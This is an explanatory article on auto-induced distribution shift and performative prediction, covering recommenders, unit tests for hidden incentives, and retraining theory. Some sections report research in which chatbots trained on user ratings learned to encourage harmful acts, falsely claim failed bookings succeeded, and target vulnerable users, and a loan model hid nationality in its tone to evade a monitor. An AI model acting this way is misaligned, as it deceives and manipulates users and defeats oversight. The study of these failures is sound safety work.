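# Auto-induced distribution shift: AI systems that change the data they are trained on

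## How a deployed system changes its own data

Auto-induced distribution shift (ADS) is a change in a machine-learning system's data caused by the system's own predictions or actions. The usual example is a recommender, the software that chooses which articles or videos a website shows to each visitor. Suppose the site's operators score it on how accurately it predicts what people click. A rise in this score doesn't show whether the recommender got better at predicting or the visitors became easier to predict. Visitors can become easier to predict if those with erratic tastes stop visiting, or if those who stay come to like whatever the site keeps showing them.

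Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They would count the second route in a news recommender as a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it.

### What shifts

A learning system is trained on a collection of past examples, called training data. For the recommender, each example pairs an input x (a visitor and what the site knows about them) with an outcome y (what the visitor clicked). Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit these pairs. Much of machine learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no example affects any other and that all examples, past and future, come from the same fixed probability distribution. If this assumption is false, the fit may not carry over to future visitors. Distribution shift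 is a change in that probability distribution over time.

The probability of seeing a particular input together with a particular outcome splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Either factor can change. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), for example when different people start using the site. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), for example when the same person, offered the same choice, now clicks something else.

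A hypothetical example shows how a change in a recommender's audience, or in that audience's behavior, can raise its accuracy without making it any better at predicting the readers it started with. A site has 1,000 readers and two sections, sport and politics. Half the readers are sport fans who click sport 90% of the time, and the other half click either section at random. The best possible predictor is right 90% of the time about the fans and 50% of the time about the rest, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the readers who click at random leave, accuracy rises to 90%, but on half the audience. If they stay and the recommender shows them sport until they click it 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 85%.

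Krueger and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism for each kind of shift. An outlet that publishes inflammatory content may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which then improves the recommender's measured performance. For concept shift, they cite the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before, and so presumably take more interest in similar stories. How much real feeds change their users is a separate, empirical question.

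### Snow, collisions and asthma

Much distribution shift is not caused by the model. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor trained only on summer data. Its inputs change in winter, when the roads are snowy, but the snow would have fallen without the predictor. Auto-induced distribution shift covers only changes that would not have happened without the system. A log of drifting data can't establish this on its own, because it doesn't show what caused the drift. If readers leave a news site, for example, they may have left because of its recommender or because an election ended.

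ADS isn't always harmful. A collision-warning system that works prevents the crashes it predicts. But the resulting records contain many alarms with no crash afterward. If someone retrains the system on them without accounting for the effect of its warnings, the new version learns that the danger signs are harmless.

Medical records can be misleading in the same way. Krueger and colleagues cite an example from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive care. If a hospital used the model to decide who could manage with less care, these patients would lose the treatment that had made them low-risk, which would be harmful ADS. This harm is hypothetical, and the original pattern came from doctors, not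 the model. The shift would begin only once somebody acted on the prediction. Krueger and colleagues mention one proposed remedy, from Schulam and Saria (2017), which is to model the counterfactual directly by predicting how a patient would fare with less aggressive treatment.

Krueger and colleagues consider the collision alarm acceptable because its effect on the data, fewer collisions, is also its purpose. A news feed that changes its readers' interests works against its purpose, which was to predict the interests they already had. Measured accuracy is a poor guide to this difference, because the shift each system causes lowers the useful alarm's accuracy and raises the manipulative feed's.

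### When the shift pays

A system can shift its own data without any incentive to do so. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a model that summarises short passages of a book, then summarises those summaries, and repeats this until it has a summary of the whole book. The team trained each new model on summaries that a different model had written. When the new model runs on an entire book, it reads its own summaries, which fall outside its training data, and the mismatch gets worse at higher levels. The paper calls this ADS. This side effect was apparently tolerable. The team did not measure its severity systematically, but more training on the bottom level generally produced better-rated summaries one level up.

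With the recommender, the shift raises the score, so a training process that favours high scores may come to favour the shift. To discuss this, Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" in a technical sense that implies nothing about what a program wants:

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if training would teach the learner that behaviour at a rate above chance, given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.
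- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way.

On the invented site above, an incentive to lose the undecided readers exists simply because sport fans are easier to predict. Whether it is revealed depends on how the recommender learns. Even if it is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive which people away may be too hard, or because another method, such as changing the readers' interests, may raise the score more. One hidden incentive of this kind has long been familiar in machine learning. A model would score higher if it memorised the answers in the test set, so researchers keep the test set away from the learner.

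An operator who sees no sign of manipulation can't conclude that the incentive is hidden, because the learner may have been too small or trained too briefly, or the behaviour may have been absent by chance.

Krueger and colleagues propose controlling which incentives training reveals, so that designers don't have to foresee how a system might manipulate its users. They think it is intractable to write a score that includes a penalty for every possible side effect, such as driving readers away or changing them. Learning the score from human feedback has the same problem, because a system can please people more by changing what pleases them.

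Hiding a system's incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that it won't change them, since it can do so by accident. Krueger and colleagues still often prefer this to preventing the change, because a system with an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed would have reason to stop them from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

### Why a myopic learner should leave its future data alone

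The simplest way to hide the incentive is to make the learner myopic, that is, to train it only on the immediate result of each action. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, the training objective is usually a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A myopic learner has γ = 0. Take a recommendation that costs 0.1 points today but makes the reader more predictable, which is worth 0.05 points on each of the next ten visits. With γ = 1 it is worth 0.4 points overall, and training reinforces it. With γ = 0 it is worth −0.1, and training discourages it. A shift in the data can only pay off later, so a learner that gets no credit for later results should have no reason to invest in one.

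In ordinary reinforcement learning, such investment is intended. A robot that learns to walk changes what its sensors detect from then on, and its designers want it to. In textbook supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known outcomes, the i.i.d. assumption rules this out in theory. The difficult cases fall between these two, such as a supervised model that keeps learning from live traffic and whose designers wrongly assumed that it has no influence on that traffic.

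A learner may also be myopic when the system around it is not. Engineers often train many copies of a learner and keep the ones with the best results. This outer loop can favour a copy that happened to push its users in a profitable direction, even if no copy got credit for doing so. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, adding an outer loop sometimes revealed the incentive without any change to the performance metric.

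### The name and its neighbours

Krueger and colleagues write that they were far from the first to study ADS. They added the question about incentives and, later, the name. On 6 May 2019, Krueger presented *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, written with Maharaj, Shane Legg and Leike, at a workshop on safe machine learning. The abstract refers to hidden incentives for distributional shift; they added the term "auto-induced" in the longer paper, which appeared online in September 2020. Parallel research on performative prediction, the study of models that influence the outcomes they predict, had begun with a first paper in February 2020. ADS is broader because it also covers systems that act without predicting anything.

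In research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, Ji, Yang and colleagues' survey (2023) treats ADS as one of two challenges that come from distribution shift. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that happened to fit the training data and competently pursues it in situations where the intended goal would call for something else. In their account, the original and shifted distributions are both given in goal misgeneralization, whereas in ADS the system alters the distribution through its own behaviour to gain reward. Another survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), also lists ADS as a cause of misalignment and adds that it can arise even if the training data closely mirrored the real world at the start.

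This distinction is not sharp. "In order to gain reward" is narrower than Krueger and colleagues' definition, which includes side effects such as the book summariser's. A system can also cause the shift that exposes its own misgeneralized goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples, worth a point each, while monsters chased it. The agent lost a point when a monster touched it. Shields earned nothing, but a monster that hit a shielded agent disappeared along with the shield. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a monster-free world that its training had barely covered. It then kept gathering shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples.

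In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of its environment, then earned almost nothing for a long time until it learned to leave some standing. When the minimum regrowth rate was set to zero, the trees never grew back. This ADS greatly reduced the agent's own future reward, so it makes no sense as a long-term strategy for gaining reward.

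The survey by Ji, Yang and colleagues offers very little on remedies for ADS. The revised version of its chapter, which draws on work up to 2024, covers several kinds of methods. Some train a model to do well across many data distributions, for instance by minimising its error on the worst distribution in a chosen set. Others fine-tune away its reliance on misleading features, add inputs designed to make it fail, or train it alongside other agents. All of these methods prepare a model for data unlike its training set, but none represents how the data depend on the model or checks whether training rewards the model for changing the data. Training alongside other agents comes closest, since other agents can react to what the system does.

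Broader training can still help with side effects. Shah and colleagues stopped the shield-gathering by lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps, so that the agent experienced the world without monsters while it was still learning. But this works only if training can include the situations the system will later create, and the system is still rewarded for causing the shift when the shift itself raises its score.

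Whoever runs such a system first has to test whether the learner exploits its influence when trained as it will be in deployment. They will also need to retrain the model on data that its previous version helped produce, which can go wrong even when no incentive is at work. And because a learner can change people without any incentive to do so, they have to measure and limit its effects on users.

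## Testing whether a learner exploits its influence

A recommender that doesn't change its readers may just have failed to find a way to do so. To rule this out as far as possible, Krueger and colleagues devised unit tests, named after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. Each test is an environment so simple that a learner that can learn to exploit ADS will almost certainly do so. If the learner still behaves as intended, its training method probably hides the incentive.

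### A guessing task and a game against oneself

In the supervised test, the learner receives no inputs. At every step it guesses two numbers, which the environment then draws from bell curves centred on zero. The loss for a step is the sum of the two squared errors, and the intended answer is (0, 0). If each number has a variance of 1, that answer gives an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step.

The learner can also cheat. Whenever its second guess is above 0.5, the first number is exactly 0 on the next step, so guessing 0 for it produces no error. The bad second guess adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the error. The learner's total error is therefore about 2.25 on the first step and about 1.25 on every later step, as long as it keeps the second guess just above 0.5. It predicts the second number worse than before, but its total error falls because the first number has become trivial to predict.

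An ordinary supervised learner shouldn't learn this strategy. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each guess a little in the direction that would have reduced the error on the current step. For the second guess, that direction is, on average, back towards zero. The strategy reduces the error one step later, which the calculation leaves out.

The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the other player is the learner's own previous move, which it can't observe. The rewards are:

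| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward on the current step by half a point and lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. Steady cooperation therefore earns 0 per step, and steady defection earns −1/2. But the learner in this test is myopic (γ = 0), so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later. A recommender makes the same trade when it gives up a click today to get a more predictable reader tomorrow.

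Plain learners, with nothing selecting among them, passed both tests almost without exception.

### What selection changes

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune a learner's settings while it learns. It works as follows:

1. Train many learners in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. Score each learner on the last step of the interval.
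3. Overwrite the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including both what they have learned and settings such as the learning rate.
4. Randomly adjust everyone's settings a little, and start again.

Populations trained this way often failed both tests, even though the learners inside the loop were as myopic as before. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain an outlier that happens to cooperate, and when selection happened more often.

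One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale than the learners. If the interval is ten steps, a learner that happens to cooperate throughout ends it with a reward of 0, while one that defects throughout ends it with −1/2, so selection keeps the cooperator.

This explanation must be incomplete, because populations also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was exploiting a correlation in that case. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it is probably collecting the better rewards in the bottom row of the table. In a population of steady cooperators, one that switches to defection earns 1/2 once and gets copied, but from the next step on earns −1/2 and ranks near the bottom.

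The paper tests the time-scale and correlation explanations separately, using a different learner for each. An outer loop that adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which fits the time-scale explanation. The test of the correlation explanation used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets −1/2 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, the two averages stayed close together and the learner cooperated most of the time.

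That result depended on how Krueger and colleagues initialized the learner. They gave it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set the opening state as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it isn't evidence that ordinary Q-learning often behaves non-myopically.

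The population results matter more in practice because a company that keeps whichever version of its recommender does best on live users is running an outer loop. Its test therefore has to include the selection step.

### Moving the learners around

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run one copy of the environment per learner, and each learner moves to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to the next learner to arrive. This raises a rival's score relative to its own, so selection no longer favours cooperation. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

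In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. It also stopped every Q-learning run from settling on cooperation. It worked less well in small populations with short intervals between selections. With ten learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

It did much worse in a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with loyal types arriving more often. A small neural network trained to predict clicks picks the top article, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. The environment then makes two changes:

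- The loyalty of that type of user changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article. This produces covariate shift.
- Its interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003, and a rescaling step keeps its overall level of interest constant. This produces concept shift.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. They compared recommenders trained without selection to recommenders trained with it, where copies of the most accurate replaced the least accurate every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

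A more accurate recommender might cause more shift among its users even if nothing rewarded it for doing so, so comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is more informative. Recommenders under selection caused more shift than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues take this to suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a weak prototype's small effect on its users is poor evidence that a stronger successor's effect will also be small.

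Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuited to this setting because the copies drift apart and the best recommendations come to differ between them. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, but groups of readers on a real service would.

The simulation can't show how much real feeds change people, because its designers wrote the shift into the rules. The results also held only when the audience started evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests.

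### When one turn is enough

A short horizon doesn't stop a learner from exploiting its influence if the influence and the reward fall within the same step. For example, a chatbot's reply influences the user before the user rates it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated the problem with small language models of the time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and the starting model had already had safety training. Within a few rounds it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

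- *Therapy.* Users tempted by drugs or violence gave good ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- *Booking.* The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
- *Advice.* Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did enjoyed it and rated the rest of the chat more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so many more users went ahead.
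- *Politics.* The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe.

Williams and colleagues note that such behaviour can count as ADS, but some cases fit better than others. The therapy and politics chatbots mostly exploited wishes and opinions that users already had. The advice chatbot changed what its users did, which changed the feedback it received. This is the clearest case of ADS among the four, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic.

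They then made only a small share of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to identify these users from cues in their background descriptions, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from those of the original model, so an operator who checked only average behaviour would see nothing wrong.

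The mitigations had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one, which was harder to spot.

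All the users in these experiments were simulated. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significantly greater harm than with horizons of one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result isn't good evidence that long horizons are safe.

A related failure reached real users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the account doesn't isolate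 how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release failed in a way that fits the simulated results. The model did well in automated evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. This trial favoured sycophancy because the model was flattering the users who judged it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. It began a full rollback on 28 April.

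In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could well reduce flattery that people come to regret. But it also lengthens the horizon, and a system trained on satisfaction months from now can gain by making its users easier to satisfy. Changing the length of the horizon doesn't remove the problem when the reward comes from people's reactions.

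### Blocking a path to the reward

Instead of ignoring the future altogether, a designer can ignore only the part of it that runs through the user. This is the idea that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence, and they give political beliefs as a likely example. Training then proceeds roughly like this:

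1. Choose a default action, such as showing a standard selection of articles.
2. Estimate how the reader's preferences would develop after the default action.
3. Score each candidate action as if the preferences developed in that way, while letting its other consequences unfold normally.

Suppose an article would make a reader more predictable for the next ten visits and also reduce bandwidth costs next month. The score excludes the gain from predictability, because it depends on a change in the reader, but includes the bandwidth saving. A myopic learner would ignore both benefits.

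Side effects remain possible, so the method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving this is an open challenge. Experiments alone also can't identify the quantities the method needs, except for effects over a single step, so the designer has to rely on assumptions about how preferences respond. If those assumptions are wrong, the score can still reward manipulation.

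A later approach keeps the learner myopic but gives it foresight from outside. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, train an agent on

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer judges whether the plan looks good, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can then learn long-term plans, but only those whose value the overseer can foresee.

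In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, such as by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

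The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one variant, the team calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and recording the result. The model being trained learned to encode nationality in a way the frozen copy detected. This suggests that, for a recommender, calculating approval from readers' later clicks would restore the incentive the method is meant to remove.

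Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't prevent a chatbot from being sycophantic within a single reply, and their analysis shows that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They expected the method to reduce performance somewhat and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, advising more monitoring first.

### Predicting which training setups reveal the incentive

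The unit tests compare a handful of algorithms in toy environments, and researchers have recently begun to study similar questions in language models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes four small games with built-in loopholes, including one that allows tampering with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

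A theory could replace some of this trial and error. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework concerns traits in general and would still have to be applied to influence over users. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates what such an analysis might look like. In its toy example, a trait that plays no part in the reward still becomes more common if it tends to occur alongside rewarded actions, much as cooperation spread through Krueger and colleagues' populations. A trait that none of the available actions displays can't spread. By the same logic, a recommender that never happened to influence its readers during training would have no chance to learn that doing so is rewarded, and a test that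 found no exploitation might reflect only a lack of exploration.

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get reward, whatever the task. Such a model could look for ways to influence its users even in situations its training never covered.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. The blogger vigji tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find this effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026).

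## Retraining a model that moves its own data

A model that has shifted its own data may no longer fit that data. The usual response is to retrain it on data collected since the last version was deployed, deploy the new version, and repeat. But each new version shifts the data again. The process might converge, diverge or cycle, and even if it converges, the resulting model might be a bad one.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) set out the framework that later research builds on. In one example, a bank charges more interest to applicants it expects to default. The extra interest makes default more likely, so a model fitted to past loans underestimates the risk of default, which its own predictions increase.

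### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that appears once someone deploys the model with those settings. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. The map allows for both covariate shift and concept shift, but it depends only on θ, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever someone deploys it, regardless of which models came before.

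If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on an example z, and E stands for an average, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively stable model θ_S is the best fit to its own data:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_S).

The data stay fixed here while the candidates compete, so an operator who deploys θ_S and retrains gets θ_S back. A performatively optimal model θ_O has the lowest performative risk of all:

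θ_O = the θ that minimises E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

Now the data change with the candidate.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ and that the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Before deployment, heads come up 70% of the time, so the first model predicts 0.70. Deploying it raises the true probability to 0.74. The retrained model predicts 0.74, which raises the true probability to 0.748. Further retraining converges to the stable model, which predicts 0.75 and matches the true probability.

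The optimal model predicts an 83% chance of heads, although heads then come up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

An operator can check a model's stability by retraining it on data from a single deployment and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to certify. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would have produced.

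### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges under conditions on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity* (ε) limits how strongly the data respond. If two models differ by 1, their data distributions differ by at most ε, measured by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Smoothness* (β) limits how strongly training responds to data. If an example changes by 1, the slope of the loss changes by at most β. The slope must also change gradually as θ changes.
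- *Strong convexity* (γ, here unrelated to the discount factor) means that the loss, plotted against θ, is a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear lowest point.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. To see why, take two versions of a model that differ by 1. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their losses differ by at most εβ. For a loss with curvature γ, changing the slope by at most εβ moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ, so the retrained versions are closer together than the originals were. In the coin example, the gap to 0.75 shrinks by a factor of five each time, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

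If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 when it is higher. Retraining from a prediction of 0 then gives predictions of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Outcomes can also jump at a cutoff in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

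How often to deploy a new version also matters. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares deploying after every small update with collecting more data between deployments. Frequent deployment works well when the data respond weakly to the model. When they respond more strongly, waiting leads to faster convergence, with fewer deployments but more data.

### When the model's influence is strong

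The theorem offers no guarantee for a platform whose predictions largely determine what people do. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this case with an example about watch time. A video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. Average watch time is

a × quality + b × prediction,

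where the first term is the "stable signal", the part that doesn't depend on the model, and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform retrains with squared error plus a penalty d on large predictions, so that

new prediction = (a × quality + b × old prediction) / (1 + d).

Take a video with a × quality = 6 minutes and b = 1.5. Starting from 0, the predictions without a penalty (d = 0) are 6, 15, 28.5 and so on, growing without limit. With d = 2, they are 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, approaching 4. Each change in the prediction is b/(1 + d) times the previous change, which is 1.5 times when d = 0 and 0.5 times when d = 2. A large enough penalty therefore makes the predictions converge for any positive b. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback.

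An operator can calculate b from three successive predictions. The steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 3.5 are 1 and 0.5. Their ratio, 0.5, equals b/(1 + d), and 1 + d is 3, so b = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The stable signal can be calculated from the same numbers as 3 × (3 − 0.5 × 2) = 6. The method also works on the diverging run, where the steps are 9 and 13.5, so an operator can diagnose a runaway loop after a few rounds.

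The penalised result preserves what Hardt calls the direction of the stable signal. A video with a signal of 3 minutes instead of 6 ends at a prediction of 2 instead of 4, so the ranking and the ratios are right, but the scale is wrong. When the prediction is 4 minutes, visitors actually watch for 6 + 1.5 × 4 = 12 minutes. Correcting the prediction to 12 would not help, because deploying it would raise watch time to 6 + 1.5 × 12 = 24 minutes.

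Hardt also gives a formula that converts the penalised result into the stable model of the original, unpenalised problem. For b = 1.5, the formula gives −12 minutes. This satisfies the equation, since 6 + 1.5 × (−12) = −12, but it is useless as a prediction, and retraining moves the model away from it. Whenever b exceeds 1, the formula turns positive signals negative and so reverses the ranking. A platform that only needs to rank videos should keep the penalised predictions.

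The result assumes ample data and a model flexible enough to fit each video. Deployment can change how often each kind of video appears, as long as none disappears. Most importantly, preserving the ranking requires b to be the same for every video. Suppose a second video has a stronger signal, 7 minutes, but responds less to promotion, with b = 0.5. With d = 2, it settles at 7/2.5 = 2.8, below the first video's 4, although it is the better video. The platform can still recover b separately for each video, but not if b or the signal changes from round to round in an unknown way.

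The mathematics shows only that retraining eventually settles on the part of the response that doesn't depend on the model. That part may be item quality, but it may also be the appeal of a lurid thumbnail. Hardt's summary is therefore optimistic in saying that if 90% of a click is due to display ranking and 10% to item quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality.

### Randomising over past versions

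Farina and Perdomo reach stability with "no-regret" algorithms, without any assumption about how the data respond. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight and scored on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods, including gradient descent and retraining on all the data collected so far, are no-regret under suitable conditions on the loss.

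The operator runs such an algorithm for T rounds, keeps every version, and then makes each prediction with a version drawn at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable up to an error equal to the average regret, meaning that no single model would outperform the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T for suitably curved losses.

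In the coin-flipping example, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 when each version trains only on the latest outcomes. If each version instead trains on all past outcomes, the predictions run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and approach 1/2. No single model is stable in this problem, but the mixture of models becomes stable. A similar guarantee holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, as they plausibly do when a recommender changes its users gradually.

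The operator no longer has a single model, so two people with identical records may get different predictions, which would be hard to defend in lending or medicine. But finding a single stable model may be infeasible. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is computationally hard in general once the data respond strongly to the model.

The theorem also assumes bounded losses, and a bound can hide a runaway loop. Suppose the video platform uses no penalty but caps predictions at 60 minutes. The predictions run 6, 15, 28.5, 48.75 and then stay at 60, because visitors watch for longer than the cap. This point is stable by definition. But every other video with a positive signal and the same b ends there too, so the platform can no longer tell good videos from bad ones.

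### Choosing what to aim for

Stability therefore can't be the only goal, and retraining can even lead to the worst available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example. In a simple version, θ lies between −1 and 1, the data always equal z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. This loss is half the squared error, (θ − z)²/2, minus z²/2, which rewards outcomes far from zero.

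Retraining treats the data as fixed, so the bonus has no effect on it and θ is set to the latest z. Each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0. At that point the prediction is perfect, but the bonus is zero and the total loss is 0, the highest that any deployed model can have. At θ = 1 or θ = −1 the total loss would be −0.25. The example meets every condition of the convergence theorem, with εβ/γ = 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data depend only weakly on the model, but here their bound is larger than the distance between the two, so it doesn't guarantee that they are close.

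Miller and colleagues conclude that operators should minimise performative risk directly. One way is to deploy variations of a model and see which does best. Another is to estimate the distribution map first, then use it to search for the best model without deploying each candidate. Both involve learning how people react to the system and choosing a model partly for the reaction it causes.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways in which a new model θ can improve on the current one, φ:

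PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data from D. The first term is the loss on today's data, and lowering it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss that comes from moving the data, and making it negative is *steering*. In the coin example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the first term by 0.007, since 0.83 is a worse prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The bracket is −0.011. The whole improvement comes from steering.

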